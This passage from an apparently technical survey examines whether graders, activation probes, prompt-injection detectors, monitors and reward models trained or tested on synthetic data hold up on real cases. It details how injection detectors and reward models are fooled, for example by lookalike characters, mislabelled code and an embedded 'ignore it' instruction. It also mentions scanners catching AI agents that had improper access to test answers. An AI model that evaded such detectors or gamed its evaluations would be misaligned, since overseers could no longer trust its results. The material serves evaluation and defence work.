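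The overall figure of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so some of the fall may come from differences in the probes' scales rather than from poor ranking within a dataset. Fomin's 95% confidence interval, 0.911 to 0.915, is also much too narrow as a guide to new sources, because it accounts for the choice of prompts but not the choice of datasets. Accuracy on the left-out datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16 points, so accuracy on a new dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% upwards.

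One likely cause of the gap is that 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source is enough to label their prompts correctly. Going by the sizes of the datasets, always choosing the more common label in a prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The activations do contain information about the source. When Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset, it was 89.1% accurate with the raw activations that the main probe used. Accuracy was 96.6% with features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into parts that are easier to interpret.

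Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, because it also appears when the analysis includes only mixed datasets. In that analysis, accuracy fell by an average of 41.1 points, or 12.5 without a dataset that is 95% malicious. No mixed dataset could have lost as much as 41.1 points in the main results, which suggests that Fomin retrained the probes on mixed datasets alone. If so, the probes could not have learned shortcuts from single-class data, but they also had much less variety to learn from, which may have widened the gap. The 12.5 points are a loss of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8.4 points of area.

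To find individual shortcuts, Fomin measured how well each feature's weight in the classifier survives the removal of a dataset:

retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A feature whose weight barely changes has a retention near 100%. One feature that seemed to separate malicious from harmless prompts well had a retention of 3%, because nearly all its weight depended on a single dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 50% as shortcuts. For Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts. That share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 30% and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

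Deleting the 14 features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features contained the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The datasets also contain different kinds of attack, and a probe may do badly on a left-out dataset because its training data included nothing similar. Leave-one-dataset-out testing cannot distinguish the effect of shortcuts from the effect of unfamiliar attacks.

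Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. Four ways of reweighting the data changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.0 and 0 points. Training the classifier to hide the source from a second classifier added 0.4 points, and deleting shortcut features from the Gemma probe added 0.7. The seventh remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, compared with 0.02 for random directions, so information about the source seems to overlap with information about whether a prompt is an attack. The effect varied by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on one and a loss of 34.4 on another.

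### Thresholds and separate kinds of shift

A classifier can rank unfamiliar cases well and still fail because its threshold no longer suits them, as some of the lie detectors did. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors for this problem. Biswas set each threshold so that about 1% of the harmless prompts in a standard dataset would trigger an alarm, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The table compares ProtectAI's trained detector with a Qwen model prompted to act as a judge.

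| Detector and test | Area under the curve | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, standard dataset | 0.960 | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Qwen judge, injections in documents | 0.909 | 80.5% | 0.1% |
| ProtectAI, standard dataset | 0.882 | 54.8% | 1.0% |
| ProtectAI, injections in documents | 0.424 | 69.3% | 39.7% |

The Qwen judge still ranked most attacks above harmless documents, but nearly all its scores were now below the threshold. A lower threshold would probably recover many of the missed attacks. No threshold would fix ProtectAI's detector, which ranked attacks below harmless documents more often than not. The thresholds were unreliable from the start, because 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the standard dataset is only four prompts.

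A common check on calibration would have missed some of these problems. It sorts cases into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of attacks in it:

calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share of attacks in the bin|

Prompt-Guard-2, a detector from Meta, had a calibration error of 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. That is only slightly better than the 0.072 (60/838) that a useless detector would get by giving every input a score of zero. On the attacks alone, Prompt-Guard-2's error was 0.907, which means that it gave them an average probability of about 9%. Its scores were very poor as probabilities, but with a threshold of only 0.004 it still caught 78% of the attacks.

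Biswas also emphasises that the detectors were nearly certain about the attacks they missed. This finding adds little, because any missed attack must have scored below the detector's threshold, and the three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports results for different kinds of shift separately instead of averaging them together. Shire and Kim kept all paraphrases of a prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data. Their best detector then had an F1 score of 0.988 on ordinary test cases, with false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless ones. It raised false alarms on 31.4% of harmless prompts about security and related topics, taken from public collections. They chose these topics because they are difficult, so the 31.4% figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic.

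Changing the threshold did not solve this. Among the thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or above, the lowest false alarm rate on those prompts still averaged 22.6%. Training on extra harmless prompts that the team wrote nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but much of the problem remained on the public ones. A developer who tested only on the team's prompts would have thought the problem was solved.

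The separate results also show that a detector can miss attacks in one kind of text and raise false alarms in another. A smaller detector caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 43.5% in text about code. In legal text, it raised false alarms on about a quarter of the harmless prompts, although this rate varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim also found that their best detector had an F1 score of 0.997 on template-made test cases and 0.983 on the others. About half the difference could come from the mix of cases rather than from templates being easier. Attacks make up 86% of the template-made cases and 43% of the others, and F1 rises with the share of attacks. A detector that missed 1.5% of attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of harmless prompts in both groups would score about 0.991 on the template-made cases and 0.984 on the others.

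### How judges age

Developers usually train a grader on answers from existing models and then use it on answers from later ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) imitated this with difficult mathematics problems. They trained graders on answers from four weaker, mostly older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and tested them on answers from five stronger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so a grader could not succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer.

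All nine combinations of judge and training method did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The stronger models' mistakes may simply be harder to spot, so Singh and colleagues also trained new judges on the stronger models' answers. These did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than the old judges on the same test. Combining the two results separates the effect of harder answers from the effect of old training data:

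change for the old judge = (new judge on new answers − old judge on old answers) − gain from retraining

A Llama judge trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of good and bad judgments, lost 5.5 points. Retraining it on up-to-date data gained 7.0 points, more than making up for the loss, so the old training data was the problem. The same model trained only to imitate good judgments lost 4.1 points, and retraining recovered only 0.3. The gain from retraining exceeded the loss in six of the nine combinations.

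The new judges also worked fairly well on old answers, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the old judges. Training an old judge further on new answers reduced the loss for all three models the team tried. For Llama, the loss fell from 5.5 points to 2.9.

The experiment groups models by strength rather than release date. Qwen2.5, one of the strong models, came out in September 2024, a month before Ministral 8B, one of the weak ones. All the models are well behind current ones, so the size of the loss may be different now.

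Judges often had more trouble with new questions than with new models. They scored up to 10.2 points lower on answers to unfamiliar questions than on new answers to questions from their training data, and only one of the 18 results showed an improvement. A test that uses new answers to old questions can therefore overstate a judge's accuracy even if it contains no repeated text.

### When training on synthetic data works

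Graders trained on synthetic data can work well on real data. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. They used about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o as training data. On six outside datasets, five of them natural, the mean area under the curve was 0.916.

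McKenzie and colleagues took unusual care with the training data. GPT-4o's first texts relied too much on particular words, so the team had it invent varied situations first and then write texts about them in four languages and several lengths, tones and formats. They also removed texts that a simple word-based classifier could identify from words such as "trivial". A word-based classifier did much worse than the probe on the outside datasets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary. But words could still mislead the probe, which rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the team deleted "emergency".

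The score of 0.916 makes the result look more impressive than it is. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, and the team dropped unclear cases from both, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases, though human checks mostly supported its labels. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The team had also used samples from four of the six datasets during development. The probe beat nearly all the language models on one of the other two datasets and lost to nearly all of them on the other. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting improved its performance.

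The choice of what to detect probably mattered as much as the care taken with the data. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three tasks on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. The high-stakes data included four of McKenzie and colleagues' datasets. The table gives the median area under the curve, first for training and testing on generated conversations, then for training and testing on samples from the evaluation datasets.

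| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Samples from evaluation datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Replies harmful to a person | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

High-stakes medical and chatbot conversations apparently have enough in common that a probe trained on one works on the other. A needless refusal and an answer that contradicts a supplied document are both failures to follow an instruction, but learning to detect one helps little with detecting the other. The instruction task was possible, since probes trained on the evaluation datasets themselves reached about 0.98 on all three tasks. Many graders also have to detect errors that have little in common, so the high-stakes result may not extend to them.

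Checkervarty suggests using transfer between kinds of conversation to estimate how much training data a probe needs. If there are K kinds and the transfer score is T, a mixed training set must be larger than a set of the right kind alone by a factor of roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

For instruction following, K is 6 and the measured factor was about 5. The formula gives 5.1 with the transfer score from the evaluation datasets but only 3.0 with the score from generated conversations. A developer who measured transfer only on synthetic data would therefore underestimate how much data the probe needs.

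## From a synthetic score to an estimate for real use

The usual formula for margin of error can overstate the precision of a score on templated cases, because it assumes that the cases are independent, and cases from the same template are not. For a grader that is right on 95% of 5,000 such cases, the formula gives a margin of only ±0.6 percentage points. Even with an exact score, we couldn't predict what share of the grader's alarms would be right in real use, because that also depends on how common bad outputs are there.

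### Why 5,000 cases can be worth only 82

A grader tends to treat cases from one template alike, so each extra case adds little information. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they interview people in groups, and they use a correction described in Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook *Survey Sampling*. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers that judge several texts by the same person:

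design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases per template. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the grader's results that lies between templates rather than within them. It is 0 if the template makes no difference, and 1 if the grader gets all the cases from a given template right or all of them wrong. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

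Suppose that the 5,000 cases come from 25 templates, so m is 200, and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, so the cases give about as much precision as 82 independent ones. The margin of error grows from ±0.6 to ±4.7 percentage points. The grader's true error rate on templates of this kind could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 10%.

Making more cases from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 cases per template instead of 200, it would still be about 75, and adding more cases could not raise it above 25 / 0.3, or about 83. If the 5,000 cases came from 500 templates, the effective sample size would be about 1,350 and the margin of error would be ±1.2 points.

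*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which measure the correlation from the test results, so nobody has to guess ρ:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers all pairs of different cases i and j from the same cluster, counting each pair in both orders. If scores in a cluster tend to be above or below the average s̄ together, most of the products are positive and the margin widens. Miller applied this to Anthropic models' results on three tests. Accounting for clusters multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into several languages, and by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

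*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of templated school mathematics problems. Qiu had a small Qwen model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from ten templates. In the ten-template tests, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

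Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, raised this figure only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates vary. Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot on 15 other questions and widened the intervals to match, which raised the figure to 93%. A developer who has only a few templates therefore needs evidence from outside the test to calculate an accurate margin of error.

The ρ of 0.3 in the invented example is plausible. Qiu's pilots gave about 0.74. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance knowledge, has 5,180 questions generated from 118 rules and reports a ρ of 0.896, which would make the questions equivalent to about 130 independent ones. That ρ looks too high. When the paper treats each rule as one observation, its intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which corresponds to about 500 independent questions. The reported spread of accuracy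 between rules also implies a ρ of only about 0.24 for a model that is right 75% of the time. These figures describe models answering questions, and a grader's ρ could be higher or lower.

Clustering matters much less in some tests. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), people on Chatbot Arena rarely reuse a prompt, so their votes contain little clustering of this kind. Comparing two models on the same cases also reduces its effect, because a template that is hard for both barely changes the difference between them. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, into 14 subjects and compared nine pairs of closely ranked models. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mostly from particular subjects.

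Asking the same judge to rate the same answer again is an extreme form of repetition. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten such ratings on the VerifyBench dataset carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

### When bad outputs are rare

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad outputs and raises false alarms on 2% of good ones. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is (95 + 98) / 2 = 96.5%. If in real use only 1 output in 1,000 is bad, then among 100,000 outputs the monitor will, on average, catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise false alarms on 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones.

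| | Bad outputs | Good outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags, about 4.5%, are right. This share is called precision. If b is the share of outputs that are bad, s the share of bad outputs that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, then

precision = bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

Even catching every bad output would raise precision only to 4.8%. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be right. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, compared with this monitor's 98.0% in use.

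Whether a precision of 4.5% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a person or a more expensive model reviews each flagged output, the monitor is useful, because bad outputs are 45 times as common among those as among all outputs. If each flag blocks a user's request, the monitor will block about 20 good requests for every bad one.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. Its scanners are language models prompted to read records of AI agents at work and look for flaws in the tests the agents were taking. One scanner, based on GPT-5.4, looked for tools that had failed. It caught 74% of the failures, raised false alarms on 11% of the other transcripts and had an accuracy of 88%, but only 16% of its flags were correct. These rates imply that about 3% of the transcripts contained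 a tool failure. If half of them had, 87% of the flags would have been correct.

When bad outputs are rare, small changes in the false alarm rate have a large effect on precision. If the first monitor's rate were 4% instead of 2%, its precision would be 2.3%. A templated test may not measure the false alarm rate reliably, because its good cases are often tidy reference solutions. Developers have little reason to rely on such cases, since they can easily collect a large sample of natural outputs, nearly all of which are good in this setting.

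### Reweighting and the errors it cannot reach

When a test contains the wrong mix of cases, a developer can sometimes correct the score afterwards. Mohl and colleagues had to do this because they deliberately reviewed a high proportion of flagged transcripts, which were more likely to contain flaws. They counted each reviewed transcript as many times as needed to represent the others in its group. For example, if people reviewed 25 of a benchmark's 200 unflagged transcripts, each reviewed transcript would count eight times.

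In the reviewed sample, the tool-failure scanner caught nine of ten failures and raised false alarms on 29% of the other transcripts. Reweighting lowered the catch rate to 74% and the false alarm rate to 11%. The one missed failure counted heavily because it came from the large group of unflagged transcripts, of which the team had reviewed only a small part. With only ten failures, the 74% is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 42% to 100%).

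A developer can reweight by error type in the same way, multiplying the accuracy on each type by that type's share of errors in use. This removes the mix term but not the difficulty term, so the score is still too high if real errors are harder to catch than injected ones, as they were in Mahmud's comparison of hardware bugs. Reweighting also requires a test that contains every error type, and the test in the first section's arithmetic example had no unjustified assumptions.

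No weight can fix that omission, because the correction would have to multiply zero cases by something. With that example's figures for swapped numbers and skipped cases, the test shows only that the grader's accuracy in use lies between

0.3 × 99 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 0 = 57.7% and 0.3 × 99 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.3 × 100 = 87.7%

The range is 30 points wide because the missing type makes up 30% of errors. Dropping that type and rescaling the other two weights to add up to 1 would give 57.7 / 0.7 = 82.4%, which is 8 points above the 74.2% in the example. Collecting a modest number of natural cases would help much more. If a developer collected 50 real unjustified assumptions and the grader caught about 55% of them, the margin on that type would be about ±14 points. Since the type has a weight of 0.3, it would add only about ±4 points of uncertainty to the total.

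Qiu encountered both situations with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Choosing repositories at random and then tasks within them lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points, because small repositories counted too much. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias. But only three repositories were large enough for tests that took all 40 tasks from one repository. Tasks from the other nine could never appear in those tests, so no weighting could guarantee an unbiased estimate for the whole set.

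### What a sample with no misses can establish

Testing on natural errors avoids these problems, and a fairly small sample can be informative. Suppose that a grader catches all n errors in a random sample of natural ones. If its missed error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit on p with 95% confidence, and for small p the result is close to a simple formula known as the rule of three:

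upper limit ≈ 3 / n

A grader that misses none of 300 natural errors therefore has a missed error rate of at most about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers as 299 cases for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Kaur, of the security company APIsec, applies the rule to how often models produce harmful output, but the arithmetic is the same for graders. One miss among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

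The 300 cases must all be bad outputs. If 1 output in 1,000 is bad, someone would have to examine about 300,000 outputs to find them. Checking that 300 outputs the grader accepted are all good takes much less work, but it shows only that at most about 1% of accepted outputs are bad. Even a useless grader that accepted everything would pass this check 74% of the time, because 300 random outputs would usually contain no bad ones.

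Human reviewers also miss flaws, so they need a larger sample. To rule out a flaw that affects more than 5% of transcripts, Mohl and colleagues calculate that a perfect reviewer needs to check about 59 transcripts and find no flaws. A reviewer who notices only half of the flaws needs to check about 119.

Templates weaken the rule just as they widen a margin of error. If 300 cases come from 25 templates and the grader always treats cases from one template alike, the sample counts as only 25 cases, and the limit rises from 1% to 11%. Kaur advises against simply putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the clustering instead.

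Even the corrected limit applies only to errors like those in the templates. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the failures occur on a kind of input that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. A model could then score perfectly on the test and still fail almost constantly in use. Any limit on failures in use therefore requires an assumption that links the test cases to the real ones.

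### When synthetic data can bound the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, work out an assumption that would be enough. They divide all possible cases into regions, which for a grader could be types of error. They then compare the grader's results on synthetic and real cases within each region. In the limit of very large samples, they derive two inequalities:

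true error ≥ synthetic error − Σ pᵢdᵢ

Σ qᵢaᵢ ≤ synthetic error + Σ qᵢdᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of real cases in region i, qᵢ is the share of synthetic cases there, and aᵢ is the real error rate in that region. The last quantity, dᵢ, is the average difference in loss between a random synthetic case and a random real one from the same region. (Loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one.)

If the synthetic cases are spread across the regions in the same proportions as real cases, qᵢ equals pᵢ, and the left side of the second inequality becomes the true error. The true error then differs from the synthetic error by at most Σ pᵢdᵢ. Matching the proportions removes the mix term, and dᵢ bounds the difficulty term. Estimating dᵢ requires some labelled real cases, so the method can supplement real data but not replace it.

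The result shows what a developer would have to establish, but templated tests rarely meet its conditions. For example, a program that produces swapped numbers in 90% of its cases has the wrong proportions. Hoang Thanh and colleagues do not know the real proportions either, so in their practical method they estimate them from the generator's own output, on the grounds that good generators imitate real data closely. They also suggest that the left side of the second inequality approaches the true error as the regions shrink. That does not follow if the generator produces the wrong proportions, because smaller regions would not correct them.

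The bounds can also be very loose for right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose a grader errs on 4% of cases in every region, whether real or synthetic. A random real case and a random synthetic one will have different losses 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of the time. The upper bound on the true error is therefore 4 + 7.7 = 11.7%, almost three times the correct figure, even though the synthetic data are perfect. The bound becomes tight only when the regions are so small that the grader gets everything in a region right or everything wrong. A developer with enough labelled real cases to define such regions could probably estimate the error rate directly.

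Hoang Thanh and colleagues base their method on the theory's lower bound. They generate many synthetic cases and keep the ones that make the bound as high as possible. A high lower bound could show that a grader is worse than its developer hoped, but showing that a grader is reliable requires an upper bound. The method estimated errors better than its competitors in experiments on simulated data and tables of records, but they did not test it on graders of text or code.

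### Uses that do not require a realistic mix of errors

Synthetic cases give stronger evidence when the conclusion does not depend on how common or how subtle natural errors are. For example, if a judge gives different verdicts on a minimal pair of answers that differ only in the number of blank lines, it has a flaw, even if the answers are artificial. The proportion of verdicts that change may differ in real use, but a developer can start looking for the cause straight away.

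*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, presents a tool that generates tests of this sort. The tool paraphrases an answer or changes its spacing or length, then checks that the judge's score stays the same. It can also rewrite an answer so that the right verdict changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. Dev and colleagues tested four judges on small samples from four benchmarks, with 10 or 16 cases per test.

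No judge was reliable throughout. On two of the three benchmarks with spacing tests, the judges scored lowest on average on those tests, and they did better on paraphrases. Dev and colleagues conclude that typos would probably disrupt judges more than changes in meaning would, but they did not test typos. The judges also seemed much less reliable on PERSUADE, a set of student essays marked from 1 to 6, partly because the main measure counted only exact matches. Their marks still correlated with the expected ones at 0.90 to 0.96.

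The tool can also edit records of AI agents so that they break a rule. Three judges were right about 14 of 16 such records, and Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People had to correct 14 of the 16 edited records before using them, mainly because the editing model's safety training interfered with the edits. Most of the simpler tests needed no such corrections, and reviewers accepted the generated cases for three of the benchmarks without changes.

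Another sound use is to vary the size of an injected error and see how detection changes. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) put 357 errors into 30 recent scientific papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters, and each kind had three levels of severity. For example, a subtle numerical error might be a small mismatch between a figure in the abstract and the same figure in the text, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

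Nearly all twelve reviewing systems found a larger share of the errors as severity increased. Three of the strongest found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors, while two small models trained specifically on reviewing data found less than 5% of even the blatant ones. The systems ranked in almost the same order at each severity level, so the team's choice of severity barely affected the comparison.

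The breakdown by kind of error also suggested what to improve. On the astrophysics papers, the team's own system, Skepthical, found 46.7% of the citation errors, and no other system found more than 26.7%. Skepthical always retrieves the cited papers. The coding agent Claude Code could have done so too, but its logs showed that it never did. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data covered that literature well.

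Zubeldia and colleagues also ran every system on unaltered papers. For most systems, a panel of language models judged fewer than 10% of the flags on these papers to be clearly false. For flags about mathematics, the share was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of flags, so they are not false alarm rates as defined in the first section. Skepthical found 70.6% of the injected errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning, but neither figure estimates the share of real errors it would find. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that the injected errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally.

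Synthetic failures can also help develop a grader, as long as they stay out of its final test. Mohl and colleagues found few clear flaws in their natural development data, so they made more by altering tasks and prompts. In some cases, they gave the agent the solution to see whether a scanner would flag it. Agents often ignored the solution and attempted the task honestly, so the transcript showed no clear flaw. When the team told agents to reveal that they had the answer, for example by announcing it, the scanners almost always flagged the transcript.

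These announcements were much less realistic, and including them in the final test would have raised the scores. On natural test transcripts, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught 70% of the cases in which an agent had improper access to answers, and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner caught 42%. Even these figures may be somewhat high, because the people labelling the transcripts could see what the scanners had written about each one.

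### A synthetic test that made a defence look useless

Synthetic cases can also understate how reliable a model is. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that read images will disclose private information, such as passwords and phone numbers. Although it tests a model's defence rather than a grader, developers face the same question of whether a result on synthetic cases will hold on real ones.

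A program made 500 images of sticky notes with invented personal details. In each test, the user claimed they couldn't read their own handwriting and asked for help. Wang and colleagues then repeated the test with a system prompt that included an instruction to protect private information, and ran both versions on a small set of real screenshots, including emails, forms and chat messages. The table shows how often each model disclosed the details.

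| Model | Synthetic, no defence | Synthetic, with defence | Real, no defence | Real, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.2% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Claude 4 | 74.4% | 2.2% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.6% | 60.6% | 50% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 20.4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

On the synthetic images, the defence seemed to have no effect on Gemini 3 Flash. On 24 real screenshots, it cut disclosures from 12 to none. That change is too large to be due to chance, although by the rule of three the true rate with the defence could be as high as about 12%.

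Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 65% for Gemini's undefended rate on the synthetic images. The interval is narrow because there were 500 images, but they all followed the same sticky-note design, so it does not account for how the rate might vary between designs. The defence also cut disclosures from 89.6% to 0% when Gemini received the personal details as plain text, so Wang and colleagues attribute its failure on the synthetic images to the sticky-note template. Checking that the defensive prompt reached Gemini in the synthetic run would be worthwhile, because a faulty setup would also leave the rate at exactly 60.6%.

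## How reward model benchmarks are built

Most published figures on reward model reliability come from a few public benchmarks. Building a benchmark involves five choices, each of which can introduce a bias.

| Choice | Common option | Possible bias |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Questions from existing tests | Reward models may have trained on the same questions |
| Way of making bad answers | A weaker model, an edit, or an instruction to fail | The author gives the answer away, or the errors are easier to spot than natural ones |
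| Source of the labels | A language model | Reward models that share its tastes score higher |
| Number of answers per prompt | Two | Guessing earns 50%, which squeezes strong and weak graders together |
| Averaging | Equal weight for each subject | A few cases in a small subject can decide the ranking |

Each new benchmark changed some of these choices to fix a fault in earlier ones.

### RewardBench

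Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench mostly from existing datasets. It has 2,985 pairs of answers in four sections. In many Chat pairs, one answer came from a much stronger model than the other, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. Most Safety pairs contrast a refusal with a reply that complies with a dangerous request. Reasoning contains 984 pairs of programs, most of which differ by only one or two tokens. It also contains 447 mathematics pairs whose right and wrong answers had different formats.

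Chat was too easy to separate good reward models. Of the 20 highest-scoring open models in the paper, 18 scored above 90% on it.

Chat Hard includes pairs in which the bad answer is a good reply to a slightly different prompt. These artificial pairs can be much harder than ordinary ones. Starling-RM-34B ranked 91.0% of one set of ordinary chat pairs correctly, but only 31.3% of the artificial pairs. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did better on the artificial pairs, ranking 83.6% of them correctly, compared with 71.0% of the ordinary ones.

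Lambert and colleagues averaged the scores in a way that gave the flawed mathematics pairs a lot of influence. They counted a fifth section of older preference data at half weight, so each of the four main sections makes up 1/4.5, or 22.2%, of the final score. Mathematics has fewer than half as many pairs as code, but the two count equally within the Reasoning section, so mathematics makes up 11.1% of the final score. A reward model that rose from 50% to 100% on the mathematics pairs by recognising their format would gain 5.6 points overall, more than the 3.3 points between the top two models in the paper.

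### One author for both answers

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write both answers for most of *RM-Bench*. They objected to pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, because a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the stronger model's style. Its score is then weak evidence that it can detect small errors.

RM-Bench produced its errors differently for each subject. For chat, it used a jailbreak to make GPT-4o put factual mistakes into its own correct answers, such as replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" in an answer about Schrödinger's cat, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, it sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and kept a right one and a wrong one, so GPT-4o made these errors without being told to. In part of the safety section, GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies,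 so a reward model could still pick the right reply by recognizing which model wrote it.

Liu and colleagues also controlled for style. Each answer has a short version, a long plain-text version, and a long version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the good answer with each version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Three are labeled easy because the good answer has the more elaborate style, three are normal because the styles match, and three are hard because the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

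The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. It scored 28.4% on hard mathematics comparisons, far below chance, so style evidently had a large effect on its scores.

RM-Bench drew its mathematics and code prompts from the same pool as RewardBench, which allows a rough comparison. The six models that appear in both papers' main results scored between 72.5% and 86.4% on RewardBench's Reasoning section, but their averages over mathematics and code on RM-Bench were between 51% and 59%.

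Several changes contributed to this fall of 19 to 28 points. RM-Bench has no format cue in mathematics, and its errors are natural. It also leaves out prompts that GPT-4o always got right, which removed many easy prompts and left only 228 of the 984 code prompts. The mismatched styles probably explain only a small part of the fall, because across all subjects these models' average scores were 3 to 4 points below their scores on matched styles.

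### Rewriting the old cases

reWordBench, from Wu and colleagues, keeps RewardBench's cases but alters them in ways that should not change which answer is better. The table shows how pairwise accuracy changed for three of the ten reward models they tested.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (v0.2) | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92 → 90 | 89 → 88 | 93 → 93 |
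| Add typos from neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase everything | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Swap letters for identical-looking characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Quote the good answer before the prompt, and say to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Swap the answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| Label every line of both programs "bad" | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
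| Label the correct program "bad" and the faulty one "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The largest drops came from traps that rarely occur in ordinary use, such as misleading comments in code, so the size of those drops is weak evidence of everyday error rates.

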